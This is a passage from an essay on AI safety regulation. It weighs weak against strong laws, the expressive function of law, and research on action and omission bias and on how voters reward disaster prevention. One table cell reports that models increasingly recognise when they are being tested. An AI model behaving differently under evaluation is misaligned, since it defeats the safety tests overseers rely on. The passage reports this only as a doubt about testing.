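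Some people who had opposed earlier bills agreed. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, wrote with a co-author from the other party that "Washington lacks urgency" (Ball, 2026, *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*).

The early internet shows how a long delay can do harm. Researchers were writing about its security problems by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines online, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. The authorities convicted him, but the weaknesses remained, and they became much harder to remove as businesses came to depend on the network. Bommasani and colleagues treat the delay as a missed opportunity. It probably was, though strict security rules in the 1970s might also have slowed the spread of a very useful network.

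A gap between technology and law does not by itself show that any particular law would help. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and removes a tenth of the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if that chance is above 1% a year. If it removes only a hundredth, the chance has to be above 10%, and if it removes nothing, the rule isn't worth its cost however great the danger. People who call for urgency mostly argue about the size of the danger, but whether a rule is worth passing depends just as much on how well it works. For climate change, a review commissioned by the British government estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of global GDP a year and that inaction would cost 5% to 20%. Nobody has comparably well-tested models for making such estimates about AI.

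Policymakers can therefore use urgency to excuse a bad rule, just as they can use a call for evidence to excuse delay. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, think this is already happening. They compare American policy to software that engineers have patched too often to meet deadlines. They argue that the federal government, in its rush to regulate frontier AI, is stretching laws that Congress wrote for other industries, and that each patch makes the next one harder. They blame this haste partly on earlier delay, since the government failed for decades to regulate the large technology companies, and they want Congress to create an expert agency.

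Writing laws before a crisis would help legislators act quickly and avoid drafting errors. In an April 2026 column for The Progressive, a student called for crisis legislation that Congress could pass as soon as it had the votes, and for legal authority to shut down a dangerous AI system at once. But the legislation is meant to cover triggers that nobody has yet imagined, so the powers would have to be broad, and officials would still have to decide during a crisis whether an alarm was real.

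### What a weak law might do

Michael Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, wants a much more demanding measure, an international ban on developing superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He doubts that weak rules can do much to prevent extinction, but he describes several ways they might help.

The simplest way weak measures can help is by directly reducing the risk a little. Mandatory safety tests have some chance of catching a catastrophic fault before it does harm, and limits on chip exports may slow development abroad and ease the pressure to race. Weak rules that require companies to publish test results, or that protect employees who speak out, can also reveal frightening behaviour that would otherwise stay hidden. This only helps if someone acts on the warning. Before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised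 against flying in the cold, but managers overruled them.

Dickens's best argument is that weak laws can prepare for stronger ones. A government cannot enforce a ban on superintelligence unless it knows who is able to build it, so it will need some way to monitor developers or their chips. This holds whether or not a first law makes the public more likely to support a second. Dickens is less confident that weak laws change what politicians consider acceptable. He found examples on both sides, and the research on small first steps is mixed.

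His judgements on particular measures are uneven, which makes them more useful than a general verdict on weak laws.

| Measure | How it might help | Dickens's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports | Slow development in other countries | They may build their own chip industries, a worry he dismisses |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Give officials facts on which to base a later shutdown rule | Models increasingly recognise that they are being tested |
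| Published safety frameworks | Let outsiders press companies to improve | Companies may write frameworks that commit them to nothing |
| Notice of large training runs | Tell governments what companies are doing | He cannot see what notice achieves on its own |
| Incident reports | Show officials and the public what can go wrong | The first clear incident may come too late |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes dangerous conduct inside companies | The effect on extinction risk is probably small |

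He is doubtful about notice of training runs, while Casper and colleagues are enthusiastic about registration. They want the information because it would improve later decisions, including a decision to do nothing. He already thinks he knows what governments should do, so he values information mainly as a means of getting them to do it.

Dickens sees two main drawbacks to weak laws. Advocates who work on them could be working on strong ones, and there may not be much time. Politicians who pass a weak law may also feel that they have dealt with the problem, which he calls regulation fatigue. He adds that rules slow useful technology and might interfere with better safeguards that companies design for themselves, though he doubts companies would design them. Supporting a weak law sometimes diverts almost no effort from strong ones, as when an organisation publicly endorses a bill already before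 a legislature and no stronger bill exists. Dickens concludes that weak regulations are good and strong ones "a lot better", and he would rather spend his own effort on the strong ones.

Salib (2025) makes a related argument in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. He is sceptical of AI regulation in general but defended New York's RAISE Act, which was then awaiting the governor's signature. The bill required developers who spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions against disasters. Critics, including Ball, had objected to SB 1047 and similar bills because the terms were vague and state enforcers lacked resources. Salib replies that every law has vague terms and every regulator has limited resources. He thinks it makes sense to reject a decent bill only if you can describe a better one and have reason to expect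 a legislature to offer it.

Salib makes the comparison that the politician's syllogism leaves out. He says New York's bill is better than the realistic alternatives, and he calls the average AI bill "horrible". His prediction that Congress would not act soon also held up well, judging by the stalled testing bill of 2026. But his argument works only for laws that do some good. The online essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* warns that regulations will almost certainly be misdirected and will draw effort away from safety work that matters. It is mainly about heavy regulation. A light rule does less of this damage, but it still takes up the time of the few people in a company who understand the risks.

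Tobacco regulation is a more serious problem for the defence of weak laws. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on cigarette packets saying that smoking may be hazardous. Companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning, while South Dakota was considering a skull and crossbones. According to Bommasani and colleagues, weaker federal rules then overrode the states' stronger efforts. The example that best supports acting early therefore also shows that a weak law can block a better one, even if nobody loses interest in the subject. The usefulness of a weak AI law may depend heavily on whether it bars other governments from going further. Salib opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws for much the same reason.

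### In defence of symbols

A law can also change conduct by showing people what others expect of them. Few dog owners meet a police officer on a walk, but many clean up after their dogs where the law requires it, partly because their neighbours feel entitled to complain. Legal scholars call this the expressive function of law. *On the Expressive Function of Law* (Sunstein, 1996) describes it as the function of "making statements", as opposed to controlling behaviour directly.

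Cooter, in *Expressive Law and Economics*, argues that such a statement can shift a group to a new pattern of behaviour without changing anyone's values. Suppose each of five AI developers would hold back a risky model for testing if at least three of the others did. None would start testing alone, but once all five were testing, none would have a reason to stop. A law that led each developer to expect the others to test could move all five to testing, and would then need little enforcement. If it succeeded, the law would be a substantive measure even if it contained few penalties.

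But developers may not have those preferences. In a race for customers, a developer might gain most by skipping the tests while its rivals run them, and then a change in expectations would not last. Developers also need to see whether their rivals comply, which is difficult when the tests happen inside companies. Disclosure rules would make this easier, and penalties would reduce the temptation to cheat. In *Richard McAdams's The Expressive Powers of Law*, a review of two books on why people obey the law, Rasmusen (2015) concludes that coercion seems to matter most, though much law works by coordinating or informing people.

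The effect also depends on the audience. Nadler (2017), in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, argues that people respond to a law as members of groups, so the same statement can persuade one group and leave another unmoved. President Trump has called AI safety risks a "hoax", according to Parekh. A law that many of his supporters associate with his opponents may not shift those supporters' norms at all. It is easier to defend the more modest point, made by van der Burg in *The Expressive and Communicative Functions of Law*, that a law can provide a vocabulary, institutions and procedures for later debate. Even a weak AI law might do that by defining a serious incident and assigning an office to discuss it. All such arguments are subject to Sunstein's limit that legislators should not enact a noble statement that has bad consequences.

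The other defence of symbolic measures is that they can calm people who are more afraid than they need to be. Schneier defended ankle tags for newborn babies on these grounds, and he defends the seals added to medicine bottles after highly publicised poisonings in the 1980s in the same way. A poisoner can put a syringe through the seal, but many people were afraid of what was a tiny danger. He also thinks it was probably right to station National Guard troops in American airports after September 2001, although their guns were not loaded. Several readers replied that soldiers with rifles made them feel less safe, so a measure meant only to reassure can fail to do so.

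Schneier defends security theatre only narrowly. He thinks it is usually not worthwhile, and that politicians and companies often use it to avoid the harder work of making people safe. His defence also applies only where officials can tell how large the danger is, as hospitals could from a record of about 233 abductions in 22 years.

He also points out that theatre can protect the institution that performs it. A hospital that didn't use ankle tags might lose a lawsuit even if the tags were useless, because a weeping mother would testify to the jury. If courts compared AI developers' safety documents, as Casper and colleagues propose, developers would have a similar reason to choose the precautions that look best to a jury. Courts would need independent experts to judge whether those precautions worked.

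## Whether people lean towards acting or towards doing nothing

Critics of hasty laws expect frightened people to act for the sake of acting, while critics of delay expect them to do nothing until it is too late. Psychologists have found both tendencies, sometimes in the same experiment. Which one prevails seems to depend largely on whether people see acting or doing nothing as normal.

### Regret and what is normal

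In 1982 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors. Paul owned shares in company A, thought about switching to company B and decided against it. George owned shares in company B and switched to company A. Each then learned that he would have been $1,200 better off with shares in company B. The two men hold the same shares and have missed the same sum, yet 92% of 138 people thought George would feel more regret, according to Feldman (2019), in *What is normal?*

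Kahneman and Dale Miller explained this in 1986 with norm theory. People feel worse about a bad outcome when they can easily imagine a better one, and it is easier to imagine someone doing the normal thing than departing from it. George only has to picture himself leaving his shares alone, whereas Paul has to picture a trade he never made. People who want to avoid regret will therefore tend to hold on to what they have. Where acting is normal, however, the theory predicts that someone who does nothing and fails will feel worse, so the bias should be towards action.

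Norms can also conflict. Kahneman and Miller described Mr Jones, who almost never picks up hitch-hikers, and Mr Smith, who often does. Each gave a man a ride and was robbed. Of the people asked, 88% thought Jones would regret it more, because he had acted out of character, but 77% thought others would criticise Smith more. The difference matters for officials, who may fear criticism at least as much as regret.

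Feldman and Albarracín, in *Norm theory and the action-effect*, examined the norms that a society sets. In a later paper, Feldman adds two other kinds, what a person usually does and what the situation or job calls for, and criticizes norm theory for being very vague about which kind it meant. If a researcher can decide afterwards which norm applied, the theory can explain any choice, so the most useful experiments set the norm in advance.

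There is good evidence that departures from routine hurt more. Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman (2020), in *Impact of past behavior normality*, pooled 35 experiments with 3,332 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about two-thirds of the time a random person who read about a departure from routine would report a stronger reaction than one who read about routine behaviour. In studies that showed both characters side by side, the effect was 1.98, probably because people compared the two. Kahneman and Tversky's question about the investors also used that format, so the 92% probably exaggerates how differently people feel about action and inaction.

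### The goalkeepers

The best-known evidence of action bias outside the laboratory comes from football. A penalty kick reaches the goal in about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper must choose to dive left, dive right or stay in the centre at about the moment the kicker chooses where to aim. For *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers*, Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007) collected 311 penalties from top leagues and championships and had three judges record where each ball went and what the goalkeeper did. They excluded 18 kicks that missed the goal and seven on which the judges disagreed badly.

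Goalkeepers stayed in the centre for only 6.3% of the remaining 286 kicks. When they did, they saved 33.3% of kicks, compared with 14.2% when they dived left and 12.6% when they dived right. Bar-Eli and colleagues conclude that goalkeepers would do best to stay in the centre, and that they dive because diving is normal. Since almost anyone would dive, a goalkeeper who stands still and concedes looks as if he did nothing. If this is right, the bias persists among experts who face the same decision often and have a great deal of money at stake.

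But the 33.3% comes from only 18 kicks, and ten of those (56%) went to the centre, compared with 29% of all kicks. The goalkeepers who stayed may have been lucky, or they may have guessed from the run-up where the ball would go. A goalkeeper who always stayed could not expect so many central kicks.

A fairer estimate weights the save rates by where kicks usually go. Goalkeepers who stayed in the centre saved 60% of central kicks and none of the others. Since 29% of kicks are central, always staying would save about 17% of all kicks. Goalkeepers who dived left saved 30% of kicks to the left, which make up 32% of all kicks, and 10% of central kicks, so always diving left would save about 12%. The same calculation gives 11% for always diving right.

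| Goalkeeper's choice | Kicks faced | Saves | Observed save rate | Rate with the usual mix of kicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the centre | 18 | 6 | 33.3% | 17% |
| Dive left | 141 | 20 | 14.2% | 12% |
| Dive right | 127 | 16 | 12.6% | 11% |

The advantage of staying falls from about 20 percentage points to about five, and even that depends on goalkeepers saving six of ten central kicks. If they had saved four, staying would have been slightly worse than diving left.

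Kickers would also adapt by aiming at the sides if goalkeepers always stayed in the centre, as Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledge. On the figures above, the advantage of staying would disappear once the share of central kicks fell from 29% to about 21%. Goalkeepers may still dive a little too often, but the data don't show that they are making a large mistake.

The evidence about goalkeepers' motives is also thin. Bar-Eli and colleagues surveyed 32 leading Israeli goalkeepers, 25 of whom considered diving more normal than staying. When asked how bad they would feel about conceding a goal after diving left, diving right or staying, 17 rated all three equally, including 15 who gave each the worst possible rating. Of the other 15, 11 would feel worse after staying and four would feel worse after diving. If the two answers were equally likely, 11 or more of the 15 would choose staying about 6%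 of the time. Some goalkeepers may also dive to protect their reputations with the coach and the crowd.

In Patt and Zeckhauser's environmental surveys, people could help one of two sites. They preferred improving a site to stopping one from deteriorating, although the wording made it arbitrary which site was which. Some chose to make gains even when this meant imposing losses elsewhere. Because they had nobody to impress, this preference is closer to a bias in the strict sense. It might lead people to neglect precautions against catastrophe, which stop things getting worse but produce no visible improvement. It therefore doesn't suggest that people will demand too many precautions.

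### After a loss

Politicians usually make decisions after something has just gone wrong or right. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, tested what difference this makes in four experiments on Dutch students. In the basic scenario, two football coaches have each lost their last match 4–0. Steenland fields three new players for the next match, while Straathof keeps the same team. Both lose 3–0. The students judged which coach would feel more regret.

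When both coaches had won their previous match, 91% of students thought Steenland, who had made changes, would feel worse than Straathof, who had done nothing. When the scenario didn't mention a previous match, 78% thought so. After a previous loss, only 31% did. Most students then expected Straathof to feel worse, because making changes is the normal response to a loss and Steenland could at least say he had tried.

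In the second experiment, students also rated how responsible each coach was for the defeat. After an earlier loss, they held the passive coach more responsible, with an average rating of 5.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 for the active coach. After an earlier win, they held the active coach more responsible. The differences in these ratings statistically accounted for the differences in regret.

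In the third experiment, the effect nearly disappeared when amateur teams had lost their previous match to top professionals. Only 27 of 50 students then expected the passive coach to feel more regret, compared with 38 of 50 when the previous loss was to another amateur team. A coach can learn little about whether to change his players from a heavy defeat by a far stronger team.

The fourth experiment found a drawback to acting. Of 50 students, 37 thought that a coach who made changes after a loss would be more disappointed by a second loss than a coach who made none, because the changes had raised his hopes. An official who responds to a disaster with a bold new programme may similarly avoid regret but leave people more disappointed if it fails.

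Feldman repeated the comparison between earlier wins and losses in three experiments with 937 people, and an earlier loss shifted regret towards the passive coach in all of them. The pooled effect was 0.59 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.81. But when the story was set in a society that valued inaction, people on average expected the coach who acted to feel more regret, even after a loss. Their average rating was 3.9 on a six-point scale where 3.5 was neutral and higher numbers meant more regret for the coach who acted. The average after a loss was 2.8 when the society valued action. The same accident might therefore put less pressure to act on a government that takes pride in restraint.

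Whether regret affects choices needs separate evidence. In *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, Feldman and Wong (2018) asked 82 Hong Kong students to imagine running a company's radar project. The company had spent half of the $10 million budget when a rival launched a better product. In one version, the project would close unless the student acted to fund it. In the other, it would continue unless the student acted to stop it. On a scale from 0 to 100, average willingness to continue was 57 when continuing required action and 40 when stopping required action.

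Across four such experiments, the effect was 0.37 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.53. After bad news, people leaned towards whichever option the wording presented as action, even when that meant putting more money into a failing project. An urge to act is therefore different from caution. After an accident, officials could satisfy that urge by restricting a technology or by spending more to make it work.

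### The pull towards doing nothing

The vaccine questions mentioned earlier are part of a larger body of research on omission bias. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 21 samples from 13 articles. On average, people judged harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions by 0.45 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.77. At that average, a randomly chosen judgement of a harmful action would be harsher than a randomly chosen judgement of a harmful omission about 62% of the time (54% and 71% at the ends of the interval).

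People probably do have a general tendency to forgive omissions, but its size is very uncertain. There were some signs of publication bias, meaning that studies which found no effect may have gone unpublished, though the effect remained after most corrections for this. The effect was also weaker for decisions than for judgements of blame, so omission bias explains what people do less directly than the vaccine example suggests. It may still influence officials indirectly, if they expect more blame for the harm a new rule causes than for equal harm they failed to prevent.

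Other research suggests that people lean towards inaction. *Are actions better than inactions* (Sunderrajan and Albarracín, 2021) summarises evidence that people choose inaction when acting is costly or its outcome is uncertain. Rules on a new technology usually meet both conditions. People who have missed a good opportunity also tend to turn down a later one that is still worthwhile but less attractive, an effect called inaction inertia. FORRT's *Inaction inertia*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a mixed result from 2020, when the effect depended on the scenario, and a successful replication in Brazil in 2026. If legislators behave the same way, a government that rejected a cheap early measure might also reject a more expensive one later.

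Time may weaken the preference for inaction. The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found in the 1990s that people regret actions more in the short term and missed chances more when they look back over their lives. A 2022 replication, listed in FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, found weaker effects in three studies and no such pattern in another. Even if the pattern is real, regret over missed chances may come too late to influence a legislator who faces an election in two years.

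These findings don't show whether people are more biased towards action or inaction overall. The effect of an earlier loss (0.59) is similar in size to the effect in the omission-bias studies (0.45), but subtracting one from the other would be meaningless because the first concerns regret over football teams and the second mostly concerns moral blame. It is more useful to ask when each tendency applies.

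### Before and after a disaster

Norm theory suggests that governments will tend to favour inaction before a disaster and action after one. Before anything has gone wrong, leaving a technology alone is normal, so an official who restricts it is easy to blame if the restriction does harm. After a disaster, action is normal, and an official who changes nothing has to justify that choice. Bar-Eli and colleagues similarly conjecture that governments and central banks are tempted to change economic policy in a slump, even if the risks outweigh the benefits, and to leave it alone in a boom, even if they could improve things.

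British ministers' change of mind about dog controls fits this pattern. But perfectly rational officials would often behave in the same way, because a disaster is evidence that the risk is higher than they thought. Suppose officials think the yearly chance of a serious accident with some technology is either 1% or 10%, and consider the lower figure nine times as likely. If an accident happens in the first year, they should consider the higher figure slightly more likely than the lower one. Their estimate of the chance of another accident the following year should triple, from 1.9% to 5.7%. A rule that was too expensive before the accident might easily be worth its cost afterwards.

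The third football experiment is consistent with this more flattering explanation, since students expected inaction to bring more regret only when the coaches had learned something from the earlier defeat. Changing a team after it loses 4–0 to an equally strong opponent may be good judgement. Because the inaction effect may reflect good judgement rather than error, a law passed after a disaster is not in itself evidence of action bias.

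The best test for action bias would be a disaster that gives officials almost no new information. If officials know that a hazard kills about ten people every year, the next death should barely change their estimate of the risk, so a burst of legislation after it would be hard to explain as learning. By this standard, the pit bull ban is fairly good evidence of a bias, because serious dog attacks were already common and three more added little information.

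A first major AI accident would be much harder to interpret, because it might reveal a great deal about the risk. Governments also began responding to AI before any such accident, with the orders, summits and hearings of 2023. Norm theory could explain this if expert warnings had already made action normal, but that explanation comes after the fact. The theory's prediction is more plausible if it applies only to measures that impose a burden, since a summit leaves the status quo largely intact.

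### From individuals to legislatures

None of the experiments above tested legislators. Most participants were students or online volunteers, and in the regret studies they were predicting the feelings of fictional people rather than reporting their own. When Gilovich and Medvec asked people for their own most regrettable action and inaction of the past week, they regretted the two about equally often. Zeelenberg and colleagues suggest that real regrets differ from predicted ones because people know the reasons for their own choices, while scenarios usually leave the reasons out.

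Patt and Zeckhauser think individual psychology helps predict how societies respond to threats, but they call the relationship "hardly one to one". They think legislators may be no better than citizens at such decisions, but that this hardly matters because environmental laws follow what citizens perceive. If so, voters' biases matter more than ministers', and the main question is how citizens rate policymakers who act.

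Legislatures also tend towards inaction, even if their individual members don't, because many people must agree before a law can pass. Suppose a bill needs the approval of two chambers and a president, and each has a 60% chance of approving it. If they decide independently, the bill passes only about 22% of the time, even though each leans towards action. If a shocking event makes all three respond to the same public mood, the chance may rise towards 60% even if none of them has become more likely to approve the bill. So a legislature can act slowly before a disaster and quickly after one without any change in its members' psychology.

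Inaction is also harder to identify in politics than on a football pitch. Patt and Zeckhauser point out that economists usually treat unregulated carbon emissions as the status quo and cuts as the departure from it. But one could equally treat the present climate as the status quo, which would make failing to cut emissions the bigger change.

The status quo can also shift quickly. In 1993 a ski resort in Vermont asked to install lights for night skiing on Mount Mansfield, and opponents objected that the lights would spoil the area's rural character. The state allowed a one-year trial. Night skiing lost money, but by the end of the season most people had got used to the lights, and the state let the resort keep them. A government could describe continued training of larger AI models as leaving things alone, or as allowing a rapid change that a pause would prevent. Feldman and Wong's results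 suggest that such descriptions can alter choices, at least slightly.

Zeelenberg and colleagues didn't test whether a symbolic change reduces expected regret as much as a real one. Their active coach always brought in three new players. They could have added a coach who replaced only the reserve goalkeeper and announced that he had changed the team. If people expected him to feel as little regret as Steenland, officials could escape regret after a disaster with a measure that changes almost nothing. If they expected him to feel more, officials would have a reason to make a real change.

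## What voters reward and how officials respond

Most ministers worry more about re-election than about regret. If voters reward action, officials have a reason to act even when they would rather wait. Researchers have looked for this effect in surveys, election returns and experiments on sitting politicians.

### Credit for trying

Danish citizens seem to give officials credit for trying. In two experiments reported in *Responding to problems* (Olsen, 2017), a nationally representative sample of 2,007 people rated action in public management more favourably than inaction, regardless of the outcome. This is the opposite of omission bias. Olsen links it to a "norm of action" when public bodies perform poorly, much as students expected a losing coach to change his team.

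The result applies to officials who already face a problem. Those who act and fail look better than those who do nothing and fail, though failure may still hurt them. That is enough to make an ineffective measure attractive after an accident, as long as people accept it as action. But the result comes from survey ratings, and people consider many other things when they vote.

### Disaster relief and votes

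Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal relief spending, preparedness spending and disaster damage in almost every county. Relief spending went mostly to victims, such as farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness spending covered flood defences, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. For each election, they counted the spending of the previous three years.

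The study tests whether the president's party did unusually well in counties that had received unusually large sums. It compares each county with itself over time, removes national swings such as those caused by a recession, and adjusts for the amount of damage and how the county voted last time.

Relief spending won votes. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person gained the incumbent party about 0.77 percentage points, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on the vote. Even at the favourable end of the 95% range, the same tenfold increase would have gained only about 0.1 points.

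Payments to individuals earned votes, but collective relief, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect. The study is therefore weak evidence that voters will reward a government for visible action such as legislating after an accident. People can see crews clearing debris and read about a new law, but neither gives them money. Payments do not always earn votes either. The federal government delivered more than $94.8 billion in relief after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and the president's party still lost heavily in the next two elections, perhaps because voters remembered the mishandled rescue.

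Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but some common explanations for short-sightedness fit their data badly. Voters responded about as much to spending over three years as to spending in the year before an election. They also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, even though it should have been fairly clear who deserved the credit.

Federal spending broadly followed these incentives. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Counties that had given the president's party more support received more relief but no more preparedness money. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave Healy and Malhotra a further explanation, which seems to be more about avoiding blame than seeking credit. They said that after an earthquake in California in 1989 and Hurricane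 Andrew in 1992, critics had focused on the government's failures to help victims, which drew attention away from preparedness.

### Where the $15 figure comes from

Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness spending prevents about $15 of later damage. They first measured how damage in a county changed after it had received preparedness money in the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in spending was associated with 0.105% less damage. National damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so that reduction was worth about $49.4 million, while the extra spending cost about $6.7 million. This works out to $7.37 of damage prevented per dollar in a single cycle.

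A levee lasts longer than one cycle, so they added the later benefits. They assumed that the money could otherwise earn 4% a year and that defences lose 6% of their value a year. Over four years they put these at 17% and 26%, which makes each cycle's benefit worth about two-thirds of the one before. Adding up all the future cycles gives:

$7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

The $15 estimate is much less certain than it sounds. The statistical error in the 0.105% alone gives a 95% range of about $3 to $27. Healy and Malhotra also added $1 to spending per person before taking logarithms, then treated a 1% rise in spending as a 1% rise in the resulting measure. This overstates the benefit where a county received only a dollar or two per person. The $15 is also an average and, as they acknowledge, the next dollar will do less if the government has already built the most useful defences. But they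 counted only damage to property and crops, so any lives saved would be an extra benefit. Even a return of $3 would suggest that the government was spending too little on preparedness.

### Whether voters dislike prevention or rarely hear of it

Later research casts doubt on the idea that voters dislike prevention. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median respondent who received no extra information gave 48% to preparation. They wanted to explain why support wasn't higher, but that share was far above the government's. By their count, the federal government had spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness received only about 3% of the total. However, some respondents with no firm view may have split the money roughly in half.

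Bechtel and Mannino suspected that people underrate prevention because they don't know how well it works. One group read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. That group allocated about $5 million more to preparation than the average of $44 million among people who didn't read this. Even after seeing such an extreme example, people gave preparation only about half the money, so lack of information explains some of their reluctance but probably not most of it. Personal experience of a disaster made no clear difference.

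They also asked people about a proposed dam that would save $20 million each time a local river flooded, about once every ten years. Cutting the dam's price from $14 million to $2 million raised average support by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. An official who finds a much cheaper way to provide the same protection may therefore get little credit for it.

Politicians may also misread voters. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and when people learned what their state was spending, they wanted it to spend about six times as much on each. Legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much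 as relief*, a policy brief on the research, legislators respond to what they think voters want but remain more willing to spend on relief.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters prefer disaster prevention to relief. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would put relief first. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also favored prevention.

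Gilens and colleagues then asked people how likely they would be to re-elect an imaginary governor who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, or refused to do so. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

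In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials are wrong to expect no reward for spending on disaster prevention. He thinks a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain why it is needed. The governor experiment didn't vary those conditions, so his advice goes somewhat beyond its findings.

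Real votes on prevention are rare. Gilens and colleagues found 11 comparable state referendums on disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022, and voters approved nine of them (82%). At the usual rate for such referendums, 75%, they would have approved about eight. Prevention therefore isn't unpopular, but the sample is too small to show much more. One of the measures, a $4.1 billion plan for flood defences in California, went to voters the year after Hurricane Katrina.

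Both sets of findings could be right, because Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted based on what they already knew, whereas Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had done. Journalists cover relief because it follows a disaster, but they have little reason to report on a levee that holds. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test this explanation.

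If voters like prevention but rarely hear about it, publicity should help. In the late 1990s, a FEMA programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and brought in local businesses and leaders. The change in the Democrats' vote share from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9% more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. Democrats held the presidency, so voters may have been rewarding them for the programme, but the counties could also have differed in other ways. Publicity may also influence officials directly. Gilens and colleagues describe an experiment in which local officials learned that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that required a large tax increase.

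Publicity would not necessarily lead to useful prevention, however. People in the study by Gilens and colleagues rewarded the governor's spending without being told what it had bought. They might have rewarded a useless programme equally if it had "prevention" in its name. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may have encouraged too much airport security after September 2001, which was much easier to see than most flood defences.

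### How politicians choose

Politicians also have biases. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with people outside politics. The politicians were at least as prone to several common errors. They were more likely to persist with a failing course because of what they had already spent on it, and they stuck more closely to the policy the researchers presented as the existing one. The wording of a risk also strongly influenced their choices.

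Sheffer's *Supplementary Information for "Political Accountability, Legislator Gender, and the Status Quo Bias"* reports a test of attachment to existing policy. Politicians and citizens chose between two plans, and Sheffer varied which one was labeled the status quo. If the label had made no difference, about half would have chosen the plan that carried it. The table shows how many chose it, with 95% ranges in brackets.

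| | Politicians who chose the existing plan | Citizens who chose the existing plan |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 64% (59–70%) | 65% (63–67%) |
| Canada | 76% (65–85%) | 60% (56–63%) |
| Israel | 68% (53–80%) | 64% (61–67%) |
| All three | 67% (62–72%) | 64% (63–65%) |

The 377 politicians clearly favoured the status quo, but Canada was the only country where they favoured it much more than citizens did. Members of the left-wing New Democratic Party were also overrepresented in the Canadian sample, making up 59% of those interviewed from the House of Commons but holding only a third of its seats. These figures suggest that politicians share the public's attachment to the status quo, but are weak evidence that their attachment is stronger.

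In the version of the test with heightened accountability, 65% of politicians chose the existing plan, compared with 69% in the other version. The overall difference was small because men and women responded in opposite ways. With heightened accountability, the share choosing the existing plan fell from 74% to 62% among men and rose from 60% to 72% among women.

These results count against a general action bias. Two-thirds of the politicians kept the existing plan, although a liking for action for its own sake would tend to make them switch to the new one. When politicians legislate quickly after a disaster, the cause is therefore more likely to be their situation, such as what they have just learned, what voters now expect or whom critics will blame. They could still have an action bias that appears only after something has gone wrong.

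### From floods to technological catastrophes

If these findings carry over to technology, they support norm theory's prediction of too little prevention before a catastrophe and visible action after one. They also add two reasons for the neglect: politicians underestimate how much voters care about prevention, and they get no credit for precautions nobody hears about.

Public attention after a disaster may not last long enough to sustain funding for prevention. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second question allowed only one answer, and some people may have thought the repairs were being taken care of, but the drop is still striking.

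In *Shocks and Politics*, Bussell (2025) argues that governments do prepare for natural hazards when ruling elites are motivated and the state is capable. For AI, this suggests that both expert staff and public pressure matter.

None of these studies tested responses to a technological catastrophe. The evidence on how relief and preparedness affect votes comes entirely from natural disasters, as does the $15 estimate. Olsen studied public management, and Sheffer and colleagues studied general habits of choice. Gilens and colleagues came closest, because they also asked about public health disasters. In 2023, people put prevention first slightly more often for public health disasters than for natural disasters. A pandemic could begin with an engineered pathogen, but the researchers didn't ask about that possibility.

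Natural disasters also differ from technological ones in ways that could change the results. For example, natural disasters are frequent enough to study, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. In 95% of the cases Healy and Malhotra examined, the county had at least one event that caused $50,000 or more in damage during the three years before an election.

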